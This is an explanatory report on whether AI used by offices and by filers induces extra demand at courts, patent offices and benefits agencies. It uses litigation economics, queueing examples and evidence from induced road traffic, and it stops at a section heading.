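# AI, Induced Demand and the Backlogs of Courts, Agencies and Human Reviewers

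## How waiting and effort limit what reaches an office

Induced demand is the extra use that a service attracts when it becomes larger or faster. When a city widens a crowded highway, for example, the drive gets shorter, and people who used to stay home or take the train begin to drive. Something similar may happen at courts, patent offices, benefits agencies and appeals desks. Some of them now use artificial intelligence (AI) to get through cases faster, and a shorter wait may attract cases that people would not otherwise have filed. People can also use AI to draft a lawsuit or benefit claim at very little cost. Either change could give an office more work than it had before, and the size of the increase matters to the people waiting and to the judges, examiners and clerks who have to read what comes in.

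### From intake to appeal

A filing is anything someone sends to an institution for a decision, such as a lawsuit, patent application, benefit claim or appeal. At the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), an applicant submits a written description of an invention and claims that define what the patent would cover. An examiner, usually an engineer or scientist, searches earlier patents and technical literature to see whether the invention is new, then allows or rejects the application. A rejected applicant can ask for another round of examination, or appeal to a board inside the agency and then to a federal court. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Patent Office Should Strengthen Its Efforts* (2025) that the USPTO received about 527,000 new applications in fiscal year 2024 and granted about 365,000 patents, some of them on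 applications from earlier years.

Throughput is the number of filings an institution decides in a given time. Backlog is the number of filings it has received but not yet decided. The clearance rate is the number of cases decided divided by the number received over the same period. *Clearance Rates* (2023), a National Center for State Courts guide for American trial courts, gives an example in which a court receives 1,083 cases and decides 913, for a clearance rate of 84 percent, adding 170 cases to the backlog. The backlog grows whenever the rate is below 100 percent, so a court could reach 98 percent, its best rate in five years, and still end the year with more pending cases than it had at the start.

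Only 812 of the 1,083 incoming cases in that example are new. Another 162 are reopened because someone asked the court to change or enforce a judgment, and 109 are inactive cases that became active again. The court has therefore seen a quarter of its incoming cases before, and a court that decides more cases this year should expect some of them to return.

Waiting time is harder to measure because the slowest cases are still open when anyone counts. The European Commission's *2026 EU Justice Scoreboard* (2026) uses a common estimate called "disposition time", the number of pending cases divided by the number the courts resolved in a year. A court that resolves 1,000 cases a year and has 500 pending has a disposition time of half a year.

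Backlog and waiting time usually move together, but not always. GAO's *Patent Backlog Reduction Efforts Pose Risks to Examiner Retention and Examination Quality* (November 2026) reports that the USPTO's unexamined applications fell from about 838,000 in January 2025 to about 756,000 in August 2026, while the average wait for a final decision rose by 11 percent. That backlog counts only applications waiting for a first decision, and later stages have their own queues. Requests for continued examination, the extra rounds that applicants ask for after a final rejection, have risen sharply. Law360's *USPTO Is Seeing A Rise In Continued Examination Requests* links this partly to the agency's success in reducing the first queue, so some of the work seems to have moved to later stages.

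### What it costs to ask for a decision

Courts and agencies seldom charge the full cost of a decision. The USPTO comes closer than most because every dollar it spends comes from applicants, patent owners and other users, as its former director David Kappos told Congress in *Written Testimony of David J. Kappos* (2026). But its upfront fees don't cover the cost of examination. According to the USPTO's *Unleashing American Innovators Act of 2022 Fee Study Summary Report* (2024), the agency recovers about half of that cost later, through fees that owners pay 3.5, 7.5 and 11.5 years after a patent issues to keep it in force.

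Where fees deter few people, the wait still deters some. *Induced Litigation* (George and Guthrie, 2004) compares courts to roads. Most roads are free, but drivers spend time on them, and more of it as congestion grows. Litigants likewise spend months or years waiting for a judgment. Economists call courts and roads impure public goods because they are open to everyone, but each user slows the others. Someone who sues does not bear the delay that the suit adds for everyone behind it.

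Waiting costs some filers money. When the USPTO announced that its queue was getting shorter, its director, John Squires, said that cutting the wait by a week adds about $35,000, on average, to the value of a US company. The USPTO was promoting its own progress, so it is not the most neutral source. But if the figure is roughly right, a week of delay costs the average company more than the official fees for an application (about $2,000 before discounts) and the attorney and other costs (typically more than $10,000) combined.

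Effort also keeps people out. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) uses a standard division from public administration research into learning costs, such as working out the rules and whether one is eligible; compliance costs, such as forms, documents and deadlines; and psychological costs, the strain of dealing with a bureaucracy again and again. Together with the fee, these make up the filing cost. At the patent office, the effort seems to deter applicants more than the fee does. In their fee study for the USPTO, the economists Gaétan de Rassenfosse and Adam Jaffe found that current fees, with steep discounts for small firms, do not generally stop those firms from applying. The complexity of the process and the attorney's bill are more likely obstacles.

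Schmitz and colleagues point out that some governments know such burdens reduce the number of claims and still leave the burdens in place. The British Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on past take-up, which leaves little room in them if many more eligible people claim.

Latent demand consists of the cases people would file if filing were cheaper or decisions came faster. Nobody can count these cases directly, but surveys of grievances give an idea of the pool they come from. George and Guthrie cite a study from around 1980 in which Miller and Sarat telephoned American households and asked about harms that the law might remedy. Out of every 1,000 such grievances, 50 led to a lawsuit, ranging from 451 in 1,000 for disputes after a divorce to 8 in 1,000 for discrimination. In a later RAND survey of people with disabling injuries, only 19 in 100 considered seeking compensation,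 and 2 in 100 sued.

These surveys are decades old, and not every grievance is latent demand. Many people never learn that they have a claim, or would not pursue it however little money, time or effort it took. The marginal filer matters most to an office. For this person, the likely benefit of filing is about equal to the money, time and effort required, so a small change in either decides whether they file. Even a few such people can noticeably increase intake. If 50 of every 1,000 grievances reach court and just 5 of the other 950 are then filed too, the court's intake rises by 10 percent.

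### Ten judges, then twelve

Court planners tend to leave out the marginal filer. George and Guthrie illustrate the usual calculation with a hypothetical court that receives 1,100 cases a year. In Year One, its ten judges decide 100 cases each, leaving a backlog of 100. In Year Two, the court adds two judges. Twelve judges can decide 1,200 cases, enough to handle the year's 1,100 and clear the backlog. After that, the court can decide 100 more cases a year than it receives.

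The arithmetic is right, but it depends on the assumption that the number of judges does not affect how many cases people bring. George and Guthrie call this the "justice exogeneity assumption". Economists call something exogenous when outside forces determine it. The table below follows George and Guthrie's court to the end of Year Three. In the last two rows, filings respond to the new judges from Year Two onward.

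| | Filings a year | Cases the court can decide a year | Backlog at end of Year Three | Disposition time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten judges, filings steady | 1,100 | 1,000 | 300 | 110 days |
| Twelve judges, filings steady | 1,100 | 1,200 | 0 | none |
| Twelve judges, filings up 9 percent | 1,200 | 1,200 | 100 | 30 days |
| Twelve judges, filings up 18 percent | 1,300 | 1,200 | 300 | 91 days |

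With 100 extra filings a year the court never clears its backlog, and with 200 it falls behind by 100 cases a year, as it did with ten judges. It still decides 200 more cases a year, and the people who get those decisions may be much better off. Whether a planner should regret the extra filings depends on whether those cases deserved a hearing.

Induced demand means the extra filings an office receives because its capacity or speed has increased. It excludes growth that would have happened anyway, from a larger population or a new law, but includes cases that move from elsewhere. George and Guthrie mention suits that shift from state to federal court, or from mediation to trial, so induced demand at one office can reduce the load at another. Their argument rests on the analogy with roads and on ordinary price theory, which a later section discusses. They proposed a statistical test for courts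 but did not run it. Such a test would estimate an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity, such as filings, when another, such as the wait, changes by 1 percent.

Energy economists use a related term, rebound, for the part of an efficiency gain that is lost because people use the service more. The term fits AI better than it fits new judges, because AI is supposed to cut the staff time each case takes. Suppose an office decides 1,000 claims a year at ten hours each, and AI cuts that to eight hours. The office then needs 8,000 hours a year instead of 10,000. If claims rise to 1,125, it needs 9,000 hours, and the rebound is 50 percent. If they rise to 1,250, it needs 10,000 hours again and saves nothing.

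When rebound exceeds 100 percent, total resource use ends up higher than before, which is called backfire or the Jevons paradox. The idea goes back to the English economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in *The Coal Question* (1865) that more efficient steam engines would lead Britain to burn more coal, because cheaper steam power would find so many new uses. Measured rebound in energy use is often much smaller.

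### Where AI comes in

Office-side AI is AI that an institution uses to process filings. The USPTO has expanded its AI search tools for examiners to help cut its backlog. GAO found that the USPTO has also required examiners to review more applications and reduced their training, so the fall in the backlog is weak evidence of the tools' own effect. Graham (2026) reported in October 2026, in *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*, that Barry Schindler, the acting commissioner for patents, believes AI agents (programs that can carry out tasks with some independence) could help examiners shorten the review process to one year.

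Filer-side AI, which people or firms use to prepare and submit filings, can affect all three kinds of burden that Schmitz and colleagues describe. A chatbot can put a regulation into plain language, check someone's circumstances against the eligibility rules, write the legal argument and keep track of the deadlines. Schmitz and colleagues call it agentic flooding when AI causes a surge in the number or complexity of requests that strains a government service.

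Office-side and filer-side AI can both increase filings. Office-side AI raises throughput and draws in new filings only by shortening the wait. Filer-side AI makes filing easier without raising throughput, so the queue lengthens, and the longer wait then puts some people off. Waiting times give a rough way to tell the two apart. If waits fall and filings rise afterwards, the office's own speed is a plausible cause. If filings rise while waits are getting longer, a faster office cannot be the reason, and filer-side AI is one possible cause, along with changes in the law, the economy and the population.

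The test is harder to apply once an office starts using AI to handle demand that AI may have caused. Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 surges in demand that officials or other credible observers attributed to the public's use of AI. In 21 of them, the government responded by introducing its own AI tools. Any later rise in filings at those offices could be due to the public's use of AI or the government's.

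### Longer filings

An office's workload is the number of filings multiplied by the staff time each one takes. Patent examiners have about 20 hours per application on average, and the search for earlier inventions often takes up to half of that, according to Patent Progress' *GAO Report Confirms Systemic Patent Quality Issues at USPTO* (2025). At 527,000 applications a year, this comes to roughly 10.5 million hours, or nearly 1,200 for each of the 8,944 examiners the agency had at the end of fiscal 2024. If each application took two hours longer and the number of filings stayed the same, the workload would grow by more than a million hours, as much as if the office received another 52,700 applications at 20 hours each.

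Even without AI, applications can get longer and harder to review. Patent examiners told GAO that applications have become more complex. According to Patent Progress, they also said that many applicants start with a very broad application and then file a long, complicated amendment, which examiners have even less time to review.

AI makes long documents easy to produce, however, and most offices accept text of any length. Schmitz and colleagues judged that requests had become more complex in 76 of their 84 cases, more numerous in 50, and both in 42. In German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages. These counts may understate how often requests became more numerous, because an official can recognise machine-written prose on the page, while a rise in the number of requests has many possible explanations and is less likely to be blamed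 on AI.

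## What theory predicts when an office gets faster

Someone with a grievance against a person or company can drop it, settle it privately or take it to court. To predict which will happen, economists of litigation usually start from a rule named after William Landes, Richard Posner and John Gould, who published versions of it in the early 1970s. Landes developed his version in *An Economic Analysis of the Courts* (1971) to explain why so many criminal defendants plead guilty instead of going to trial, but the same reasoning works for civil suits.

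### Drop it, settle it or sue

Let J be the amount at stake, and let p and q be the claimant's and the defendant's estimates of the chance that the claimant wins. A trial costs the claimant c and the defendant d, counting time and strain as well as money. The claimant expects to gain pJ − c from a trial, and the defendant expects to lose qJ + d. The rule follows from comparing these two amounts.

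- No action, if p ≤ c/J. The claimant expects to gain nothing from a trial, so the defendant has no reason to pay.
- Trial, if p − q > (c + d)/J. The claimant expects to gain more than the defendant expects to lose, so no payment would satisfy both.
- Settlement, in every other case.

Suppose a claim is worth $10,000 and each side would spend $3,000 on a trial. A claimant who puts the chance of winning at 30 percent or less does nothing. If the claimant thinks the chance is 60 percent and the defendant thinks it is 50, the claimant expects to gain $3,000 from a trial and the defendant expects to lose $8,000. Any payment between those sums leaves both better off, so they settle. They go to trial only if the claimant's estimate is more than 60 percentage points above the defendant's, because their combined costs are 60 percent of the claim.

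The table shows how the boundaries move when a trial gets cheaper. The second row follows an example from Li's *Online Courts and the Expansion of Litigation*, in which both sides can file papers and attend hearings online. In the third row only the claimant saves money, which is closer to what happens when someone drafts a lawsuit with a chatbot.

| | The claimant does nothing if the chance of winning seems to be at most | A trial follows if the claimant's estimate exceeds the defendant's by more than |
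|---|---|---|
| Each side spends $3,000 | 30 percent | 60 points |
| Both sides save $2,000 | 10 percent | 20 points |
| Only the claimant saves $2,000 | 10 percent | 40 points |

Cheaper trials lead to more trials in both cases, but the new trials may come from disputes that would have been settled or from ones that would have been dropped. Li shows that if both sides save the same amount, and it is no more than half the defendant's costs ($1,500 here), every new trial comes from a dispute that the parties would otherwise have settled. Disputes that people used to drop reach trial only if the saving is larger. More trials are therefore weak evidence that a reform has helped people who previously got nothing.

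If only the claimant saves money, the saving must exceed the defendant's entire costs before a dispute that used to be dropped goes to trial. With a saving of $2,000, claimants who used to give up now get settlements. Courts may still get more work, since many claimants file before they settle.

Patent applicants and benefit claimants have no opponent who could offer a settlement, so only the first boundary applies to them, and they file if pJ is greater than c. The people just below that line are the marginal filers, and some kinds of case have more of them than others. *The effects of the reform of the judicial map* (Mocetti, Pesenti and Roma, 2026) reports that when Italy merged small courts and claimants had to travel further, filings fell most in the types of case where claimants have more choice about suing.

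### What a wait does to a claim

Delay reduces J, because money that arrives later is worth less today. *Backlogs and Litigation Rates* (Bielen, Peeters and colleagues, 2017) uses the standard formula, ae^(−rt), where a is the payout, r the yearly discount rate and t the wait in years. At 5 percent a year, our $10,000 claim is worth about $9,590 today if the court takes 10 months and $9,200 if it takes 20. A claimant who pays the $3,000 in costs up front would sue if the chance of winning were above 31 percent in the faster court and 33 percent in the slower one, so the longer wait deters hardly anyone.

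But someone behind on the rent might discount the future much more heavily. At 25 percent a year, the claim is worth about $8,120 today if it is paid after 10 months and $6,590 if it is paid after 20, so the lowest chance of winning that makes suing worthwhile rises from 37 percent to 46. A queue therefore tends to deter people who need the money soon, even when their claims are just as strong as everyone else's. Courts that add interest to their awards offset some of this effect.

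Economists disagree about whether such a queue is wasteful. Yoram Barzel argued in 1974 that the full price of something people queue for is the money plus the time spent queuing. If the seller charges more money, the queue shortens until the full price is back where it was. Buyers are no worse off and the seller is better off, so the time previously spent queuing was a pure loss.

Gravelle (1990), in *Rationing trials by waiting*, replied that trials differ from ordinary goods. Peyrache and Zago (2020) summarize the argument in *The (in)efficiency of Justice*. Litigants join a list and can do other things while they wait, instead of standing in line. A trial also results from earlier decisions, such as how much care to take and whether to settle, and some of these decisions waste other people's money. If a wait discourages enough wasteful trials, it may do more good than harm. In Gravelle's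 account, the wait also deters filings until their number equals the number the courts can decide.

George Priest used this reasoning in 1989 to explain why court reforms often disappoint. When a court reduces its delay, some parties who would have settled hold out for a trial, and their cases lengthen the delay again. Priest used the term congestion equilibrium for the point where these forces balance. In a passage that Bielen and colleagues quote, he wrote that "the parties' litigation decisions will serve to offset the effects of congestion reform."

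The delay need not return to its old level. Bielen and colleagues point out that an effective reform can bring about a new equilibrium with less delay. (A later section covers their test of the theory on European courts.) How much of the improvement lasts depends on how many people the shorter wait attracts, as a small example shows.

### Full slots and a shorter wait

Suppose people would file 1,400 cases a year if there were no wait, and 20 fewer for each month they had to wait. If the office can decide 1,000 cases a year, the wait settles at 20 months. At 15 months people would file 1,100 cases and the queue would grow, while at 25 months they would file 900 and it would shrink.

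| Cases the office can decide a year | Filings a year if there were no wait | Wait | Actual filings a year | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,400 | 20 months | 1,000 | 1,667 |
| 1,200 | 1,400 | 10 months | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| 1,200 | 1,700 | 25 months | 1,200 | 2,500 |
| 1,000 | 1,700 | 35 months | 1,000 | 2,917 |

Now the office gets 20 percent faster and can decide 1,200 cases. The wait falls by half, to 10 months, and 200 more people file and get a decision each year. Because new filings take up all the added capacity, a manager who looked only at intake might conclude that the expansion had achieved nothing. *The duration of personal injury litigation* (2000) reports a similar result at a real court, where a program to reduce delay shortened the time to settlement and to verdict while the number of cases filed each year rose.

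Then suppose that AI makes drafting so easy that people would file 1,700 cases a year if there were no wait. The wait rises to 25 months (third row of the table), longer than before the office got faster (first row). The extra capacity did not cause the increase, because without it the wait would have been 35 months.

As long as some queue remains, filings in this model must eventually rise by as much as capacity does, however strongly people respond to delay. Full slots are therefore weak evidence of how sensitive filers are. The strength of the response determines how far the wait falls. If the elasticity of filings with respect to the wait is −0.2, a 20 percent increase in capacity cuts the wait by about 60 percent, because the wait has to fall a long way before enough people come forward. If the elasticity is −0.75, the wait falls by only about 22 percent.

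The figure of −0.75 comes from Italy, where Felli and colleagues found that trials 1 percent longer were associated with 0.75 percent fewer new cases. Peyrache and Zago, who report this estimate, also cite an Italian study in which longer trials were associated with more cases. That could happen if slow courts create disputes. When the legal interest rate is below the market rate, a debtor gains by refusing to pay and prolonging the case, so a faster court would give debtors less reason to refuse.

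Peyrache and Zago estimate, from data on 165 Italian courts between 2005 and 2012, that demand responds little to the length of trials. They calculate that four reforms together (better case management, splitting large courts, adding judges and moving judges between courts) would cut the average delay from 14 months to about 6, after allowing for any extra cases. This is a simulation of reforms Italy had not carried out, but it supports the view that a court can make its wait much shorter and keep it that way.

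Filings also take time to catch up. In the example, the faster office starts with a backlog of 1,667 cases, which it can now clear in just under 17 months. At first it receives only about 70 extra filings a year, and the backlog shrinks slowly. The wait is still about 15.5 months after one year and 12.5 months after five. An evaluation after the first year would find only about 80 of the eventual 200 extra filings a year. In practice the lag may be longer, because people first have to hear that the office is faster.

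### Staff hours

Office-side AI can leave staff with more work or less, depending on how much filings grow. In the same example, if AI cuts the hours per case by 25 percent, total hours stay the same when filings grow by a third, since 1 ÷ 0.75 is 1.33. If filings grow by more than that, total hours rise, which is backfire in the Jevons sense. In general, if AI saves a share s of the time per case, total hours stay the same when filings grow by s/(1 − s). That is 11 percent if AI saves a tenth of the time and 100 percent if it saves half.

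Suppose each of the 1,000 cases took ten hours, for a total of 10,000 hours a year. With AI, each takes seven and a half hours, so the same staff can decide 1,333. The wait falls from 20 months and settles at a little over three. The staff work as many hours as before, so the rebound is 100 percent and the office saves no money, even though people wait much less.

Deciding all 1,400 cases that people would file if there were no wait would take 10,500 hours, 5 percent more than the office used before it had AI, so it would have to hire. If an office has a fixed staff and demand grows past the break-even point, either the queue gets longer or the staff spend less time on each case.

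Longer filings lower the break-even point. If the extra reading adds 10 percent to the seven and a half hours, each case takes eight and a quarter hours, and the number of filings needs to grow by only 21 percent to use up the saving.

### How a faster office could end up slower

In this model, extra capacity alone cannot lengthen the wait. If the wait rose from 20 months to 22 after the office expanded, fewer people would file while the office decided more cases. The queue would then shrink, so the wait could not stay at 22 months.

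The wait can end up longer only if something else changes, such as a rise in the number of people who would file at any given wait. With a capacity of 1,200 cases a year, the old 20-month wait returns if the number of cases people would file with no wait rises from 1,400 to 1,600 a year.

George and Guthrie think faster courts could produce such a shift in the long run. They compare courts to roads, where a faster commute leads some people to move to a distant suburb and some shops to follow them. Similarly, people negotiating a contract may be less willing to give way if they know a court will settle a disagreement quickly. George and Guthrie say the shift could be large enough to leave courts more congested than before the expansion, though it could also be smaller.

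But people make these changes because the wait has become shorter, so the reason for them fades as the wait grows again. The changes could push the wait past its old level only if people were slow to reverse them. That is plausible for a family that has bought a house in the suburbs, and it might also be true of a law firm that hired staff to bring small claims when the courts were fast and now has to keep them busy.

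Demand could also shift the other way. Chappe and Obidzinski (2013), in *The impact of the number of courts on the demand for trials*, model accident victims who live at different distances from a court. Those with small losses sue only if the court is close enough, so more courts mean more suits if the number of accidents stays the same. But if potential defendants expect more of their victims to sue, they may take more care and cause fewer accidents. With this effect included, more courts can mean more trials or fewer.

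#### Cheaper filing at the same time

AI use by filers is the most direct way for waits to grow at an office that has become faster, as the 25-month wait in the example shows. The example may understate the problem because it assumes the office decides 1,200 cases a year however long the queue gets. Peyrache and Zago assume instead that completed cases rise with the number pending only up to a point, after which judges have so many cases open that they finish fewer. If the larger queue cut the example's capacity to 1,100, the wait would be 30 months. In their Italian data, this overload mattered little overall but was a serious problem in some courts.

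#### Hasty decisions

Faster decisions may also be worse. Spottswood argues in *The Perils of Productivity* that people who want to speed up litigation usually assume that speed does little harm to quality, though rushed lawyers may prepare less well and rushed judges may decide less well. Spottswood adds that nobody knows how large the effect is, because reformers have not tried to show that faster litigation is harmless.

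The filing rule suggests that hurried, less accurate review can attract weak claims without deterring strong ones. Suppose a weak claim has a 20 percent chance of winning $10,000, a strong claim has an 80 percent chance of winning the same amount, and each costs $3,000 to pursue. Only the strong claim is worth filing. If hurried reviewers make more mistakes in both directions, and the chances become 35 and 65 percent, both claims are worth filing. The office then has more to read, which could hurry reviewers further. Economists have modelled this kind of loop for patent offices, and a later section discusses their work.

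This assumes that some of the mistakes favor filers. An AI system that wrongly rejected more claims would discourage filing, although some rejected filers would appeal.

#### Appeals that still depend on people

An office may automate its first decisions and leave appeals to the same staff. Suppose filers appeal a tenth of first decisions and the appeals desk can decide 110 cases a year. When the office made 1,000 first decisions a year, the desk received 100 appeals and kept up. If automation raises first decisions to 1,200, the desk receives 120 appeals and its queue grows by 10 cases a year, or about one month of work.

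The first decision now comes ten months sooner, so people who appeal would wait longer in total than they used to only after about nine years. But if hastier decisions led 15 percent of filers to appeal, the desk would receive 180 cases a year, and its queue would lengthen by more than seven months annually. People who appeal would be worse off within about 16 months, while everyone else would still get an answer sooner. The queue would grow more slowly if the wait made some people give up on appealing, which the example ignores.

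Something similar may lie behind the USPTO's shorter first queue and longer wait for a final decision.

### Two paradoxes from road traffic

Transport researchers know of two cases in which a new or wider road makes everyone's journey slower. The German mathematician Dietrich Braess described one of them in 1968. George and Guthrie rightly say that it happens even with no extra drivers, whereas Bielen and colleagues present it as a case of new roads attracting new traffic.

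In the usual textbook example, 4,000 drivers cross a town by two routes. Each route has a narrow stretch, which takes one minute for every 100 drivers on it, and a wide stretch, which always takes 45 minutes. On one route the narrow stretch comes first, and on the other it comes last. The drivers split evenly, so everyone's trip takes 65 minutes.

The town then builds a very short link between the midpoints, so that drivers can take both narrow stretches and avoid both wide ones. A narrow stretch takes at most 40 minutes, even with all 4,000 drivers on it, so everyone uses the link. The trip now takes 80 minutes, and nobody gains by going back to an old route, because that would take 85.

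Braess's paradox could arise in an office only if filers chose their own path through it and a shortcut sent them to stages that others also needed. An online form that let claimants skip the caseworker and go straight to a hearing might cause this, if the caseworkers used to resolve many claims themselves. George and Guthrie mention work by Joel Cohen and Frank Kelly showing that the paradox can also occur in networks of queues. But most offices assign each case to a path. Italian litigants, for instance, must use their local court. AI that speeds up one stage also leaves the paths unchanged, so the paradox is a poor guide to most uses of AI.

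The other paradox, named after Anthony Downs and J. M. Thomson, involves a road and a railway that serve the same commuters. When the city widens the road, some passengers start to drive. The railway loses their fares and runs fewer trains, so the remaining passengers wait longer and more of them switch to driving. This continues until driving takes as long as going by train, which now takes longer than it did before the road was widened.

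For a court, the equivalent of the railway might be a mediation service. If the court gets faster, some people who would have used the mediator sue instead, and the service may lose so much income that it closes. Suppose that in our example the closure sends 250 more disputes a year to the court, whatever the wait. People would now file 1,650 cases a year if there were no wait, but the court can decide only 1,200. The wait settles at 22.5 months instead of 10, which is longer than the 20 months people waited before the court expanded. George and Guthrie recommend that governments expand mediation and similar services together with the courts, which would make this outcome less likely.

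The paradox depends on the alternative getting worse as it loses users. A mediator with fewer clients may struggle to pay the rent but can also see the remaining clients sooner, so the service could get better or worse. A company that keeps an invention secret instead of patenting it loses nothing when other companies apply for patents. Most people who claim a state benefit have no other agency to go to, so a faster benefits office would not draw them away from a rival service.

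## Evidence from roads, energy use and hospital waiting lists

Since at least the 1940s, transport researchers have studied the traffic that appears after new roads open, so roads offer the longest record of how people respond to extra capacity. Economists have studied similar responses to more efficient machines and to shorter waits for surgery.

### Counting the extra cars

In the Transportation Research Board's *Highway Capacity Expansion and Induced Travel* (1998), Mark Hansen of the University of California, Berkeley, describes the ideal experiment for measuring induced travel. Researchers would widen the roads in one of two identical regions, then compare traffic in the two. Nobody can run this experiment, so researchers use three substitutes. Case studies count the cars on one road before and after it gains lanes. Area-wide studies add up the driving on all the highways in a county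 or metropolitan area. Surveys ask people how they travel before a road opens and again two or three years later.

A case study of a widened road can count cars diverted from a parallel road as new trips, and it misses any extra traffic on the roads leading to the widened one. An area-wide study can account for both, but it still has to separate the effect of the roads from that of population growth. George and Guthrie consider surveys the least effective method, partly because surveys need so many respondents.

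Researchers can also mistake a change in timing for new demand. After the Zeeburger Tunnel opened in the Netherlands, rush-hour traffic across the North Sea Canal rose by 16 percent, but traffic over the whole day rose by only 5 percent. Many of the additional rush-hour drivers had probably been crossing earlier or later in the day. A faster court could attract cases that people would have filed next year anyway, and an evaluation after a few months would count them as extra.

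Hansen and colleagues followed 18 stretches of Californian highway that gained lanes in the late 1960s and 1970s, and compared their traffic growth with that of highways across the state. Ten years after the widening, the elasticity was 0.3 to 0.4, so 10 percent more lanes had brought 3 to 4 percent more traffic. They then studied California's urban counties from 1973 to 1990, allowing for population and income, and found an elasticity of about 0.6 for counties and 0.9 for metropolitan areas. George and Guthrie call these figures price elasticities, but the figures relate traffic to miles of lane, and drivers mostly give up time rather than money to travel.

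The response is larger when measured over a larger area because drivers use other roads to reach the widened one. Similarly, a trial court that speeds up could send more cases to the appeals court above it, and a study of the trial court alone would not count that extra work.

### Did the roads cause the traffic?

Planners tend to build where they expect traffic to grow, so some of the traffic that follows a new lane would have come without it. Cervero's *Induced Travel Studies Inducing Bad Investments* reports evidence of both effects in 34 Californian counties. A 10 percent increase in lane-miles was associated with 6 percent more driving, and a 10 percent increase in driving with 3 percent more lane-miles.

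Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, tried to isolate the effect of roads on driving, using data on interstate highways in 228 American metropolitan areas for 1983, 1993 and 2003. Comparing areas with more and less highway gave an elasticity of driving with respect to highway of 0.86, after allowing for population and geography. Comparing each area with itself ten years earlier gave 1.00. Neither comparison rules out that states built roads where they expected more driving.

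Duranton and Turner therefore looked for something that affected how much highway an area has today but didn't otherwise affect how much people drive there. Economists call this an instrument. They used three: the routes of expeditions between 1835 and 1850, the railroad map of 1898 and a 1947 plan for the interstate network. Highways often follow old railroads and trails, and it is hard to believe that explorers in the 1830s and 1840s chose their routes with modern traffic in mind. Using only the differences in highway that these old maps predict, Duranton and Turner estimated an elasticity of 1.03.

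That figure is less precise than it looks. The explorers' routes alone give 0.75 and the 1947 plan alone gives 1.10. With all three instruments, the margin of error runs from about 0.8 to 1.25. Still, correcting for where states chose to build raised the estimate, when it should have lowered it if states had mostly built where traffic was booming. Duranton and Turner suggest that states tended to give highways to places with weaker demand.

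They also estimated where the extra driving came from. Trucks accounted for 19 to 29 percent of it, more driving by residents for 9 to 39 percent, and people moving to the area for 5 to 21 percent. Traffic diverted from other roads made up at most 10 percent.

Most of the growth in traffic over these 20 years had other causes, however. In the average area, interstate lanes grew by 12 percent while driving on them more than doubled. At an elasticity of 1.03, the new lanes would explain a rise in driving of only about 13 percent. Similarly, if an office gets faster while its filings double, the faster processing may not have caused most of the increase.

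An elasticity of 1 is now the consensus figure for freeways, according to UCLA ITS, a transport research institute, and planners can use a calculator based on it to estimate how much driving a project will cause. Driving increases less when local roads are expanded. SSTI's *We don't need to overthink induced demand to act on it* (2025) cites a New Jersey study in which 10 percent more local road brought only 1 to 3 percent more driving. One possible reason is that few people were avoiding those roads. Similarly, an office with hardly any queue may have few people staying away because of the wait.

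Later studies outside the United States have mostly confirmed that traffic responds strongly to added highway capacity. Garcia-López, Pasidis and Viladecans-Marsal (2022), in *Congestion in highways when tolls and railroads matter*, found that more highway lanes did not solve congestion in Europe's 545 largest cities, although traffic responded considerably less where drivers paid tolls. Garcia-López, Gómez-Hernández and Sanchis-Guarner (2024), in *Highway traffic in Britain*, used the railways of 1870 as an instrument and estimated an elasticity of 1.84 for 218 commuting areas between 2001 and 2020.

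The table applies these estimates to a 10 percent increase in lanes.

| Where | Extra traffic | Cars per lane |
|---|---|---|
| 18 widened Californian highways, after ten years | 3 to 4 percent | down about 6 percent |
| Californian urban counties | 6 percent | down about 4 percent |
| Californian metropolitan areas | 9 percent | down less than 1 percent |
| 228 American metropolitan areas | 10 percent | almost unchanged |
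| 218 British commuting areas | 19 percent | up about 8 percent |

### More traffic at higher speeds

The 18 Californian highways carried more cars after the widening but were less crowded. If a road goes from four lanes to six and the elasticity is 0.35, traffic rises by about 15 percent and the number of cars per lane falls by 23 percent. Hansen could not say whether the whole network became less congested, because the roads feeding the wider stretches probably got slightly busier.

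The Dutch study *Do highway widenings reduce congestion?* (Ossokina, van Ommeren and van Mourik, 2023) measured speed directly with sensors in the road surface. It found large time savings over the six years after a widening, despite a strong increase in traffic. An early summary from the Tinbergen Institute (2020) reported a 25 percent gain in speed on the widened stretches and a 30 percent increase in traffic. The time savings had already covered 40 percent of the construction cost.

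Duranton and Turner concluded that new highways are unlikely to relieve congestion, but they measured how much people drove, not how fast, across whole metropolitan areas and over decades. Their conclusion could be right even if a widened road gets faster for some years while the roads around it fill up.

The researchers who studied Britain also argue that driving need not become slower. Their estimates suggest that 10 percent more road brings only about 7 percent more residents and jobs, and in their model an area would need to grow faster than its roads for congestion to return to its old level. They build on the economist Alex Anas, who argues in *“Downs's Law” under the lens of theory* (2024) that added capacity lowers congestion even after people respond to it. But the researchers who studied Britain did not measure speeds, and they estimate that each lane carries more cars than before.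 That might not slow journeys on a quiet road, but it is hard to reconcile with faster journeys on a busy one.

### From drivers to filers

An elasticity of 1 would affect delays differently at a court than on a road. On a road, every extra car slows the others, so if traffic grows as fast as the lanes, the trip takes about as long as before. A court with a queue decides the cases it can while the rest wait, and in the previous section's example the wait fell by half even though filings rose by as much as capacity. The closest equivalent on a road is a bridge or tunnel where cars line up to get on. Caltrans, California's transport department, is funding research into whether lane-miles are the right measure for such bottlenecks.

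Commuters can also choose every morning whether to drive, and they find out the same day whether a new lane has helped. Most people rarely sue or claim a benefit, and may have no idea how long a decision takes. Even among drivers, the response on the 18 Californian highways was still growing after ten years, so new filings could take longer to appear. Law firms, debt collectors and companies with many patents are likely to notice shorter waits sooner. They are more like trucking companies, whose traffic responded to new highways at least as strongly as other traffic in Duranton and Turner's data.

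A trip also needs only a reason to go somewhere, whereas a lawsuit or benefit claim needs someone who has, or believes they have, a grievance or an entitlement. Processing benefit claims faster doesn't make more people disabled, so any new claims have to come from the limited number of people who already had a possible claim and had not made it. AI used by filers may loosen this limit by making weak claims easier to write.

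Whether the extra demand is welcome depends on what it consists of. Hansen writes that Americans in the 19th century saw new traffic as a good reason to build a canal or railroad, because it meant people were settling the country. Extra cars bring fumes and sprawl, while an extra benefit claim may get someone money they are already legally entitled to.

### Jevons and the iron furnaces

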